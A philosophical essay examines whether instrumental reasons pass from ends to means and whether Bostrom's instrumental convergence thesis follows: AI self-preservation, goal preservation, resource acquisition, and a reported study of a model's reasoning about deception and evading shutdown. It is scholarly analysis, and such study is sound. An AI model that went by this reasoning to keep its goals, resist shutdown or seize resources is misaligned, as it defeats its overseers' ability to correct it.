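# How reasons pass from ends to means, and whether this makes instrumental convergence automatic

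## Reasons, goals and the instrumental convergence thesis

An instrumental reason is a reason to do one thing because it serves another. Someone who wants to stay dry in the rain has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that this reason depends on both the umbrella and the person. There is no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes or if the person would rather get wet. Philosophers disagree about where instrumental reasons come from and how far they extend, and their disagreement bears on a well-known argument about artificial intelligence. In that argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that agents with almost any goal would have instrumental reasons to preserve themselves and to acquire resources.

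A reason, as the term is used here, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. Philosophers call such considerations pro tanto reasons ("to that extent"), because each favours an action as far as it goes and other reasons can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought to keep quiet. If neither reason defeats the other, one may tell the joke, but it is not the case that one ought to. So "there is a reason to do it" is a much weaker claim than "one ought to do it", and the difference is easy to forget when the action is alarming.

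Staying dry is the walker's goal, which here means only that the walker aims at it. People can aim at things that there is no reason to aim at, so it helps to have a separate word, "end", for something there is reason to do or bring about. Ordinary usage is looser, and many writers use "end" for both.

A means is an action that helps to bring about an end or goal. Tools and money, which people also call means, are resources that an action acquires or uses. For example, an umbrella is a resource, and putting it up is a means of staying dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates several ways an action can help: flicking a switch causes a room to light up, playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have interfered with finishing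 the school year. An action can also count as a means when it has only some chance of helping.

Reasons can form chains. In an example from Kiesewetter and Gertken's *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, a person has a reason to telephone the dentist because she has a reason to visit the dentist, and a reason to visit because she has a reason to avoid toothache. The chain presumably ends in a reason that does not derive from a reason for something else, which Kiesewetter and Gertken call a final reason. They suggest that the reason to avoid pain is a relatively uncontroversial candidate.

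### Three questions about one agent

Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic, but the bottle she thinks is gin contains petrol. If reasons depend on how things actually are, she has no reason to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it, since drinking petrol will not get her what she wants. It would still be coherent of her to mix it, because the intention fits both her desire and her belief, and she will very probably pour the drink.

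People ask the question about reasons when they deliberate or take advice. An adviser who knew about the petrol would tell her to leave the bottle alone. Some philosophers also recognise "subjective" reasons, which depend on what the agent believes, and in that sense she has a reason to pour.

Coherence concerns only how an agent's attitudes fit together. In the standard case of incoherence, a traveller intends to go to Alaska and believes that she will get there only if she now intends to fly, but does not intend to fly. The case is narrow, because if she thinks that she could also go by sea, she can refuse to fly without incoherence. Coherence also does not guarantee that a goal is worth having. The encyclopedia entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button is necessary and sufficient for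 it. His intention to press the button coheres with the rest of his mind. Whether he has any reason to press it depends on whether reasons come from what people desire or from what is of value, which philosophers dispute.

Predicting an agent's behaviour from its reasons requires assuming that it notices those reasons and responds to them. Agents sometimes overlook reasons, misjudge them, or act for different ones. A finance minister might have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce child obesity, but introduce it only because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes an assumption of this kind explicit in claiming that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still predict some of its instrumental goals if the agent is at least minimally rational about means. Whether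 a given system behaves that way is an empirical question, and the answer can change during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested successive versions of one small language model for reasoning about deception, evading shutdown and similar behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 25% of its answers before reinforcement learning, peaked at 46% early in training and fell to 12% by the end.

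### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made two claims about what intelligent agents could want and how they would pursue it. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it has for its own sake. "Orthogonal" here means that intelligence and goals can vary independently, like two axes of a graph. In Bostrom's deliberately odd examples, an artificial intelligence's only fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi indefinitely, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

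The thesis has caveats. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complex motivations, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible in principle, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a system any goal they liked.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" only for skill at prediction, planning and working out means, and leaves open whether a fully rational agent would need something else. He borrows Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent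 would grasp and act on, a machine could be very good at planning and lack the ability to grasp them.

Bostrom argues that even if a machine could have any goal, we can predict something about its conduct by asking which things would be useful for nearly every goal. His instrumental convergence thesis says that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Sharadin calls the corresponding reasons convergent instrumental reasons, meaning reasons that agents have almost whatever their goals are. Sharadin's example is a magic button that immediately achieves one of the presser's goals, which everyone with a goal would have an instrumental reason to press.

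The idea is older than the worry about machines, and its earlier uses were hopeful. On one common interpretation, Kant argued that people with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever they want, and so have reason to want a world where people help one another. John Rawls based part of his theory of justice on "primary goods", which people would want whatever their idea of a good life.

Self-preservation is the first of five convergent aims on Bostrom's list. An agent that still exists later can act for its goal then, so even an agent that places no value on its own survival would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care about it as a means.

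"Goal-content integrity" is Bostrom's term for keeping one's present final goals from changing. An agent that comes to want something else will probably stop working for what it wants now. But an agent can sometimes serve its current goals by taking on a new one, such as a final goal of honouring its commitments, so that others will trust it enough to make deals. It is also disputed whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not, because an agent that drops a goal has not failed to take the means to any goal it still has.

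Cognitive enhancement, the third aim, tends to improve decisions. But thinking takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

The fourth aim is better technology, which means more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. Here too the agent has to weigh the drawbacks. A technology that helps one agent can also harm another, so the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons to do so.

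The last instrumental goal on Bostrom's list is acquiring resources. He argues that, with mature technology, space, time, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build computers for planning and defences for the planet. This goal does the most to make the thesis frightening, because in many situations an agent that wanted only to calculate pi would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove potential threats. Human beings might be a threat, and they are made of usable matter. Bostrom adds that agents may not have this reason if they lack easy ways of gathering resources or if rivals have already taken what is available.

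### The step from chances to reasons

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts with an agent whose goal lies some way in the future. In many scenarios, if the agent is still around then, it will be able to do things that make success more probable. This, Bostrom writes, "creates an instrumental reason" for the agent to try to be around. The premises are about probabilities, and one could check them without holding any view about reasons. The conclusion is about what counts in favour of an action, and it does not follow from the probabilities alone. For example, dropping a match in a dry field raises the chance of a fire, but that by itself gives no one a reason to drop one.

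Perhaps Bostrom could do without the word "reason". He says that he is interested in what different systems would do, so he might argue directly from what raises agents' chances of success to how they will behave. But that argument also has a gap, because agents don't always pursue what would help them achieve a goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that becoming a billionaire would be useful to him, but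 that he is very unlikely to try, given the time it would take and the risk of failure.

Neither example refutes the claim about reasons, because a pro tanto reason to get rich can exist and still be outweighed. This makes the claim about reasons easier to defend than the claim about behaviour, but it also means that it predicts less.

Bostrom expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to the behaviour of more intelligent agents because they are more likely to "recognize the true instrumental reasons" for their actions and to act accordingly. This presupposes that such reasons exist.

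Having resources is also different from acquiring them. The thesis is about what would help an agent *once attained*, whereas a reason to acquire resources is a reason to act to get them. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would only delay the milk. So even if resources are useful to have, an agent has reason to acquire them only if the act of acquiring them serves its goal.

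Sharadin observes that the argument needs a principle linking facts about what serves a goal to facts about reasons. The two main candidates are transmission principles and promotionalism. A transmission principle states when a reason for an end yields a reason for a means. A permissive version, which Kiesewetter and Gertken call Liberal Transmission, holds that a final reason for an end yields a reason for every means to it. Promotionalism holds that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sinclair, in *Promotionalism, Motivationalism and Reasons to Perform Physically Impossible Actions* (2012), had earlier used the same name for the closely related view that a desire grounds a reason for an action insofar as the action helps to promote what the agent desires.

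The choice of principle hardly matters in the umbrella case, because most people who want to stay dry also have some reason to. It matters a good deal for the machine that calculates pi. A transmission principle gives that machine a reason to acquire more computers only if there is already a reason for it to calculate pi, and the orthogonality thesis allows for machines whose goals are in no way worth pursuing. Under promotionalism, the machine has a reason to acquire the computers as long as it has the goal and acquiring them would promote it.

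## Whether merely having a goal gives a reason

All we know about Bostrom's sand-counting machine is that its goal is to count sand, and it is hard to see what reason it could have to do so. Nobody needs the total, and the machine may not enjoy the work. Without a reason to count sand, a transmission principle has nothing to pass on to the means.

Desire-based theories of reasons, including promotionalism, hold that an agent's reasons come from what it wants or aims at, so merely having a goal is enough to give it a reason. Value-based theories hold that reasons come from what is worth doing, and that wanting to do something does not make it worth doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that desire-based theories imply that the madman with the nuclear button ought to intend to press it, whereas value-based theories presumably do not.

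Philosophers often call desire-based theories "Humean", after David Hume. In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) describes a long-standing complaint that these theories at best explain how reasons pass from ends to means, and never where those reasons come from. Hubin defends the Humean view and thinks the complaint misunderstands it. Promotionalism does not need a prior reason for the ultimate goal, but critics can still ask why merely having a goal should count in favour of anything.

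### The bootstrapping problem

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks that merely having a goal does not give someone a reason to take the means to it. A would-be murderer cannot create a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. In Raz's view, the murderer has no reason at all to buy the poison, not even a pro tanto reason that is outweighed by the victim's life.

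Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, is equally firm that adopting a goal does not create a reason to pursue it. A goal can be pointless, stupid or harmful, and adopting it does not change that. Broome credits the philosopher Michael Bratman with the point that nobody can "bootstrap" a reason into existence just by adopting a goal. Suppose a student has no reason to memorize the phone book. If adopting a goal created a reason, she could give herself one by deciding to memorize it, and then cite that reason to justify the decision.

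The worry about decisions that justify themselves may not apply to a machine, since its goal might have come from its designers or its training rather than from its own decision. But a goal can be worthless however the agent came by it, and this is the part of the objection that matters for the sand-counter. Raz points out that people want plenty of things they never pursue, because they are lazy, say, or think they have no chance. A desire-based theorist could therefore agree that deciding to do something creates no reason to do it, and still hold that wanting to do it does.

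Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, objects that Raz assumes his conclusion more than he argues for it. Schroeder calls the disputed principle Schema Detach. Under this principle, if an agent has a goal and an action is necessary to achieve it, then there is a reason for the agent to do that action. The usual objections to it are counterexamples. Someone who aims to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn seems to have no reason to count them, and an aspiring axe-murderer seems to have no reason to practise his swing.

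Schroeder accepts that this is how it seems, but argues that it would seem the same if there were a weak enough reason. We talk about reasons mostly to work out what to do, so if a friend tells you that there is a reason for you to do something, you assume she means one worth your attention. You assume this even more if she doesn't say what the reason is, because there are trivial reasons for a great many actions and it would be pointless to mention that one exists. Schroeder claims, for example, that you have a reason to eat your car. That sounds false, but it sounds a little less absurd once he adds that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron and that this is about as weak as reasons get.

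This defence weakens the counterexamples but doesn't show that Schema Detach is true. If a very poor reason to count grass would sound like no reason, we can infer little from the fact that there seems to be no reason, so Schroeder needs separate grounds for the principle. The defence is also awkward to use on behalf of the sand-counter, because it works only if reasons that come from worthless goals are either weak or so heavily outweighed that they are not worth mentioning.

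### A requirement with two ways to satisfy it

If goals give no reasons, though, it is puzzling that people can go wrong by failing to pursue them. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a certain car and knows she must make an offer to buy it, but says she never intends to make one. She is going wrong somehow, whether or not the car is a good buy. A murderer who never gets round to buying the poison he plans to use may be irrational in the same way.

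A common explanation is that rationality makes a demand on the combination of goal and means. The sentence "if you have the goal, you must take the means" has two readings:

- **Narrow scope:** if you have the goal, then rationality requires that (you take the means).
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that (if you have the goal, you take the means).

On the narrow reading, someone who has the goal can comply only by taking the means, while on the wide reading she can also comply by giving up the goal. The woman can make an offer or stop intending to buy the car, and the requirement favours neither. The wide reading does not entail the narrow one. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if Ann is a widow, she has been married, but it does not follow from her being a widow that it was necessary for her to marry.

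Broome's exact version concerns what a person intends and believes at a single time. Rationality requires that, if she intends some result, believes it will come about only if a certain condition holds, and believes the condition will hold only if she now intends it to, then she intends the condition. The last belief excludes cases where she expects the condition to hold anyway. For example, the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten and has to be awake at six to do it. But she will be up at five anyway to feed the corgis, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six.

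Raz argues that the wide reading implies the same reasons its defenders wanted to exclude. Suppose someone has a reason to (either give up the goal or take the means). She can satisfy this reason by doing either one. Raz holds that people have reason to do whatever satisfies the reasons that apply to them. So she has a reason to take the means and a reason to give up the goal, though no reason to do both.

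Schroeder illustrates this with an example about milk. If you *ought* to buy a gallon of milk and the shop has two brands, it doesn't follow that you ought to buy brand A. But if you have *a reason* to buy a gallon of milk, it is natural to say that you have a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B. If reasons behave like this, and there is a reason to satisfy the wide-scope requirement, then the would-be murderer has a reason to buy poison after all.

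Simon Rippon, defending the wide-scope principle in a 2011 article, traces the problem to the word "or". "You can have milk or lemonade" normally gives permission for each. Similarly, "you have reason to take the bus or the train" normally conveys that there is a reason for each. The wide-scope principle uses "or" in the logician's sense, which does not convey that there is a reason for each option.

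Broome rejects Raz's step with a counterexample. You have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and you could avoid it by eating a good lunch or by killing yourself. Broome denies that it follows that you have a reason to kill yourself. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, his reply to critics, Raz points out that a strong reason against doing something doesn't show that there is no reason for it. He also borrows Schroeder's point that a very weak reason can sound like none. Suppose your only reason to stay alive were to water a flower this evening. Raz asks whether it would still be so clear that avoiding hunger gave you no reason to die.

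The borrowed point seems to hurt Raz's argument more than it helps. If there can be a reason to kill oneself to avoid an afternoon's hunger, too weak for anyone to notice, then there could equally be a reason to count sand that is too weak to notice. Raz can still deny that there is a reason to count sand, but he can't rely on how obvious that seems.

Broome also responds to Raz by doubting that rationality gives reasons at all. Convention requires people to offer the right hand when they shake hands, but it is a further question whether anyone has a reason to do what convention requires. Broome thinks the same question is open for rationality. (He had earlier written that people *ought* to intend the means to what they intend, and he now calls that careless.) If rationality gives no reasons, there is no reason to (give up the goal or take the means) for Raz to divide between the two. *The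 Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections as special cases of this broader worry about whether coherence matters.

Raz's own account has no special requirement about means. He thinks the woman with the car is malfunctioning because her capacity to respond to what she takes to be reasons is not working properly, which would also be true if she dithered endlessly or could never change her mind. Schroeder replies that if there is any reason to function properly, Raz's argument about dividing reasons applies to that reason too, so Raz's theory also gives the murderer a reason to buy poison. Raz could answer, as Broome reads him, that a reason to be a rational agent in general need not give anyone a reason to do what rationality requires on a particular occasion.

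### What this means for the sand-counter

On a promotionalist view, the sand-counter has a real reason to acquire computers if they would promote its goal. On Schroeder's principle, it also has a reason if the computers are necessary, though perhaps a very poor one. On Raz's view, the machine has no such reason, because nothing makes the counting worth doing. But Raz thinks agents have reasons to make worthwhile things possible, whether or not they aim at those things. The machine might therefore have a reason to acquire computers that could help cure a disease, but that reason would hardly support taking them from a hospital.

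On the wide-scope view, rationality requires only that the machine's attitudes be coherent. If the machine intends to count all the sand, believes that it can't do so without more computers, and believes that it won't have them unless it intends to get them, then its attitudes are incoherent unless it intends to get them. It could resolve the conflict either by forming that intention or by giving up its intention to count the sand.

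Perhaps none of this affects how dangerous the machine is, since a machine that has no reason to take computers from a hospital might take them anyway. This is consistent with Raz's view that people who have a goal generally believe it is worth having and pursue it because of that belief. It is less clear whether a sand-counting machine would have any belief about what is worth doing, but it might well be disposed to do whatever would increase its count.

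To predict what the machine will do, we could therefore drop the claim about reasons and rely on coherence. But coherence alone doesn't determine whether the machine will get the computers or give up on sand. If the goal were worthless and the machine could see that, we might expect it to give up, but the orthogonality thesis allows for a very capable planner that never assesses its goals. Bostrom's argument for expecting the machine to stick with sand is different. He argues that keeping a goal is itself a means of achieving it.

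### Whether an agent has to keep its goals

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end (any goal), from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. An ends-rational agent might well stop counting sand once it noticed that there was no point in it. But the instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality, because Bostrom wants it to hold for agents that have no good reason for their goals. So the question is whether an agent that simply drops its goal has made a mistake about means.

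Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her any on Monday. That night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time, because she no longer has the goal when she declines the cake. They call this the timing problem.

They claim only that dropping a goal is not instrumentally irrational. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it can be instrumentally rational.

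Many people who discussed the paper online thought it placed the mistake on the wrong day. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. On the first day she learns that she will lose this goal overnight, and never finish, unless she presses a button that preserves it. She doesn't press the button, even though she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that pressing it is necessary for that. To the critics, this decision is ordinary means-irrationality, and the wall staying unpainted on the second day is only its consequence.

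Southan, Ward and Semler agree that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself now of means one will need later. A climber who intends to go up a mountain in December should not throw away her only boots in July. But they think the goal itself is an exception. If she has no boots in December, she fails to do something she is then trying to do, whereas if she no longer wants to climb, she is not trying to climb and so does not fail.

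Broome's version of the wide-scope requirement helps here, although he did not design it for this dispute. It applies to what a person intends and believes at one time. On the first day Marian intends the wall to be blue, believes that it will be blue only if she keeps the goal, and believes that she will keep the goal only if she now intends to. But she does not intend to keep it. These attitudes are incoherent on the first day, whatever happens on the second, so the critics seem to be right about the button. The requirement forbids her to hold on to the goal while knowingly letting it lapse, but she could also satisfy it by giving up the goal immediately.

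That is enough for Southan, Ward and Semler to resist Bostrom, because if the sand-counter can stop wanting to count sand at any moment without incoherence, coherence does not require it to keep its goal. Raz gives a similar human case, in which someone intends to retire to the seaside in 20 years, makes no plans, and abandons the idea after 10. Raz sees nothing irrational in this. But the case supports their position less than it seems to, because people who abandon a plan like that have usually come to think less of it, and the sand-counter may have no view about whether counting is worthwhile.

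Promotionalism, by contrast, gives the machine an instrumental reason to keep its goal, because keeping it raises the chance that the sand gets counted. The machine has this reason as long as it has the goal, even if the reason would disappear once the goal changed. If counting sand is its only goal, and dropping that goal would do nothing for the count, the machine has no instrumental reason to drop it. To avoid this result, Southan, Ward and Semler would have to reject promotionalism or restrict it to goals that the agent will still have when the means produce their results. They could also say that acting against one's reasons is not always irrational. That is true if the agent doesn't know about those reasons, but a machine that can predict the effect of changing its goal does know about them.

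An agent with several goals is a harder case for the promotionalist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites Southan, Ward and Semler among the critics of the convergence argument, and points out that what helps with one goal may not help with an agent's goals taken together. Its example is self-preservation, but the same applies to keeping a goal. A machine that wanted to count sand and protect the beach might do better overall by giving up the goal of counting. Under promotionalism, it would still have a reason to keep that goal, and a competing reason to drop it.

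On a value-based theory, whether an agent has a reason to keep a goal depends on what the goal is. Gandhi would have had good reason to refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because killing people is wrong. Someone who would be worse off without a goal has a reason to keep it for her own sake. The sand-counter has no moral reason to keep its goal, and it has a reason of its own only if it has a well-being that losing the goal could harm. Bostrom's claim is about agents with almost any goal, so he cannot use such reasons to support it.

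### Machines that judge the future by their present goals

Some replies to the paper appeal to how goals work in computer science rather than to reasons. In that field, a goal is often a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the usual argument. If a machine is wholly fixated on maximising a utility function, and intelligent enough to see that some action would alter the function, it will never choose that action, because it would then stop maximising the current function.

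How the machine scores the future matters a good deal here. Let *s_t* be the state of the world at a later time *t*. Let *V_0* be the scoring rule that the machine has now, and *V_t* the rule that it will have at *t*. One machine might choose whatever maximises the expected value of

Σ *V_0*(*s_t*),

which is to say that it scores every future moment by its present rule. If the present rule counts grains of sand, a future in which the machine has lost interest in sand will usually get a low score, and the machine will try to avoid it. Another machine might maximise the expected value of

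Σ *V_t*(*s_t*),

which scores each moment by whatever rule the machine has at that moment. This machine would be glad to swap its goal for an easier one, such as a rule that gives every state of the world full marks. Both machines could start out counting sand.

A short planning horizon can have a similar effect. Suppose two actions would each produce ten paperclips today, but one would also make the machine want cakes instead. A machine that cares only about today's paperclips has no preference between them, while one that cares about its lifetime total will normally avoid the action that changes its goal.

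So some possible machines would protect their goals, including one that scores the whole future by its present rule. Southan has replied to objections like these that the argument concerns what instrumental rationality requires and does not predict what any particular machine will do. The reply is fair, but people who worry about goal preservation mostly want a prediction, which it does not give them. The critics' own prediction depends on how the machine scores the future, and an agent could be good at choosing means without scoring it that way. Southan accepts that future systems might keep their goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality, for example because developers build them to resemble people or today's models. But an argument based on such reasons covers fewer agents than Bostrom's thesis, which is supposed to apply even to a superintelligence quite unlike anything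 that exists now.

It is also hard to determine what counts as dropping a goal. Hubin retells an episode from *The Little Prince* in which a king boasts that even the sun obeys him, but waits until evening to order it to set. A theory of rationality that infers an agent's goals solely from its behaviour is like that king, because it counts whatever the agent does as what the agent preferred. If the sand-counter stopped after a million grains and began to watch the clouds, then under such a theory its goal could always have been to do exactly that. It would have kept its goal and promoted it perfectly. To show that the machine gave up its goal, or that it had a reason not to, we need evidence of its goal other than what it went on to do.

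## Which means inherit a reason

A transmission principle can pass on a reason only where one exists, so the sand-counter is a poor example of how reasons pass from ends to means. A better example starts with an end that is plainly worth pursuing. Suppose you have a reason to see your doctor and can see her only by taking a day off work. Then you seem to have a reason to take the day off. You could get to the surgery by bus, by bicycle or in a stolen car, but it is much less clear that you have a reason to steal a car.

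Transmission principles differ in how many of these actions they cover. The strictest principles cover only necessary means, and the loosest cover anything that would help. This matters for Bostrom's claim about resources, because nearly every agent needs some resources but few need as many as they could get.

### Means the agent cannot do without

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states three principles about necessary means, where E is the end and M is the means:

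- **Ought Necessity:** if one ought to do E, and M is a necessary means to doing E, then one ought to do M.
- **Strong Reasons Necessity:** if one has a reason to do E, and M is a necessary means to doing E, then that is an equally strong reason to do M.
- **Weak Reasons Necessity:** if one has a reason to do E, and M is a necessary means to doing E, then that is some reason to do M.

Brunero (2024), in *The Primacy of the Practical*, quotes Kieran Setiya's definition of "necessary means", on which M is a necessary means to E if the agent could do something that is a means to E, and everything she could do that is a means to E involves doing M. This is narrower than saying that M follows logically from E. If you post a letter, it follows that you post it or burn it, but Brunero points out that posting-or-burning is not a means of posting. So these principles avoid Ross's paradox, the strange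 inference from "you ought to post the letter" to "you ought to post it or burn it".

Even the weakest of the three principles has an awkward consequence. Suppose I have a reason to improve my college's policy, but any change needs unanimous approval and one old don resists every change. If killing him is necessary to improve the policy, the principle implies that I have a reason to kill him, and some philosophers deny that I have any such reason. Ought Necessity fares better here, even though an "ought" is stronger than a reason. Since improving the policy would require killing someone, I have a strong reason not to improve it. Presumably, then, it is false that I ought to improve it, and the principle does not apply.

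### Professor Procrastinate

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) presents a case that raises a problem for Ought Necessity. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He ought to review it and can do so only if he accepts, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch, in a parallel universe, gets the same invitation and would very probably write the review. Both may have the same reason to review the book, yet Procrastinate seems to have less reason to accept, which counts against Strong Reasons Necessity. If he ought to decline, Ought Necessity is false too. Weak Reasons Necessity is compatible with the case because it leaves open how much of the reason passes to the means.

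Actualists and possibilists disagree about Procrastinate. Actualists think what people ought to do can depend on what they will actually do. Possibilists think it depends only on what they can do, so Procrastinate, who is able to write the review, ought to accept and write it.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists. They hold that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to (say yes and then write). He can't do both, which seems to refute their view, especially since they also believe that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything he ought to do. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reproduces their answer. Procrastinate ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that would no longer be true, and so it would no longer be true that he ought to say no. So saying yes and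 writing, which he can do, would leave none of his obligations unmet.

The answer is ingenious, but it doesn't settle what Procrastinate should intend while he is making up his mind. Kiesewetter, in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, argues that actualism would make it impossible for someone in Procrastinate's position to be rational. It is irrational to believe that you ought to do something without intending to do it. Suppose Procrastinate believes he has both of the obligations that actualists ascribe to him. If he intends to fulfil both, he has two intentions he knows to be incompatible. If he doesn't, he fails to intend something he believes he ought to do. So if actualism is true, believing the truth about his obligations makes him irrational. Kiesewetter finds this absurd, at least for the kind of "ought" with which people conclude their deliberations.

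Stephen White criticised an earlier version of this argument in *Transmission Failures* (2017), using an example of Broome's. You ought to see your doctor, but if you took the day off you would only sit at home feeling anxious. White thinks you are irrational before you form any belief about whether to take the day off, because you aren't going to do what you judge you should. On his view, your belief that you ought to go to work is a response to this failing, not its source. Kiesewetter replies that a belief can be a response to one mistake and the source of another. Besides, you might not realise that you ought to see the doctor. Then you would not be acting against your own judgment, but spending the day at home would be no more sensible.

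Still, if you aren't going to see the doctor, you seem to get something right by going to work. Kiesewetter explains this with a wide-scope requirement, like the one Broome uses for coherence: you ought to make sure that (if you won't see your doctor, you don't take the day off). You can comply either by going to work or by seeing the doctor, so it doesn't follow that you ought to go to work.

White objects that this requirement is trivial. Seeing the doctor makes it true that if you won't see her, you don't take the day off. So if you ought to see her, you ought to make that conditional true, however miserable a wasted day would be. But this inference assumes that if you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever follows logically from it. The same assumption implies that if you ought to post the letter, you ought to post it or burn it. Kiesewetter adds that actualists in particular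 can't rely on this assumption, because it would take them from "Procrastinate ought to say yes and write" to "Procrastinate ought to say yes", which they deny.

This is a good defence of Ought Necessity for someone deciding what to do. It is less helpful to the person who sent the invitation, who can't make Procrastinate write and may reasonably hope he declines.

White's other counterexample was more damaging. Kiesewetter had argued that a reason to do one thing is an equally strong reason not to do anything incompatible with it. If Radiohead and Portishead are playing at the same time, your reason to hear Radiohead is an equally strong reason not to hear Portishead. Leaving out a necessary means is incompatible with achieving the end, so Strong Reasons Necessity follows. White imagines an agent with four equally good ways of achieving something, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The agent can combine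 the first three freely, but *z* rules out all of them. On Kiesewetter's principle, she would have three reasons against *z* and only one against each of the others, so she ought not to choose *z*, although it is just as good.

The three reasons against *z* all come from the same source, and Kiesewetter denies that such reasons add up. If Anthony needs Bea's help with a bookshelf, then someone needs Bea's help, but this second fact does not strengthen her case for helping. He concedes a related flaw in his principle. Suppose two counters are selling tickets for a Talking Heads reunion. Buying a ticket at counter A rules out buying one at counter B, but intuitively that is no reason against using counter A. He therefore restricts his principle to "non-optional" reasons, which one can't disregard without losing something. Your reason to use counter A is optional, since you would lose nothing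 by using counter B. Reasons for necessary means are non-optional, so Strong Reasons Necessity still holds for the reasons that matter to his argument. He also proposes that what one ought to do depends only on non-optional reasons.

In a later paper, *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, White argues against the weak principle as well. In his example, he could spend the afternoon with his friend Gilly, who lives north of the river, or at a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both would be worthwhile, but he has time for only one. He would have to cross the river to see Gilly. But if he is going to the exhibition, crossing the river would waste time, and he can't see how its being necessary for something else he might have done counts in favour of it. Niko Kolodny has proposed a principle that requires some probability that the action will help. White objects that people could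 then strengthen their reasons for a means merely by deciding to pursue the end.

White instead proposes that an instrumental reason favours doing something for the sake of the end. He has a reason to cross the river in order to see Gilly, but no reason to cross it and turn round. Applied to resources, this would mean that a reason to make a journey is a reason to buy fuel for it, but not to buy fuel and leave it in the garage.

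### Means that would help but are not necessary

We can achieve most ends in more than one way, none of which is necessary. If Raz has a reason to be in Oxford, he could drive, take the train or the bus, or ask a friend for a lift. Under his facilitative principle, an undefeated reason to do something gives us reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the available plans that would make doing it possible or easier.

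A reason is undefeated when no other reason defeats it. Suppose Raz can see one of three films today. All three are worth seeing, but he should see A or B rather than C. Under the principle, he has a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy a ticket for B, but no reason to buy both. He also has a reason to see C, because it is a good film, but that reason is defeated today, so it gives him no reason to buy a ticket for C.

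The facilitative principle applies to whole plans. It gives an agent only a conditional reason to take a step within a plan, which holds if the agent has adopted the plan and the plan still has a reasonable chance of working. For example, if Raz has a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today, but a strike has grounded all the planes, he has no reason to buy a plane ticket. Reasons for different plans can also differ in strength, since one plan may have drawbacks that another lacks.

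To support the principle, Raz describes Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. She has a reason to feed the child whether or not she cares, and it would make no sense to say that she has no reason to buy food. The example is persuasive, but it supports little beyond a principle about necessary means. Annabel can't feed the child without getting food somehow, so by Weak Reasons Necessity she already has a reason to get some. Raz needs the further claim that she also has a reason to use each way of getting it.

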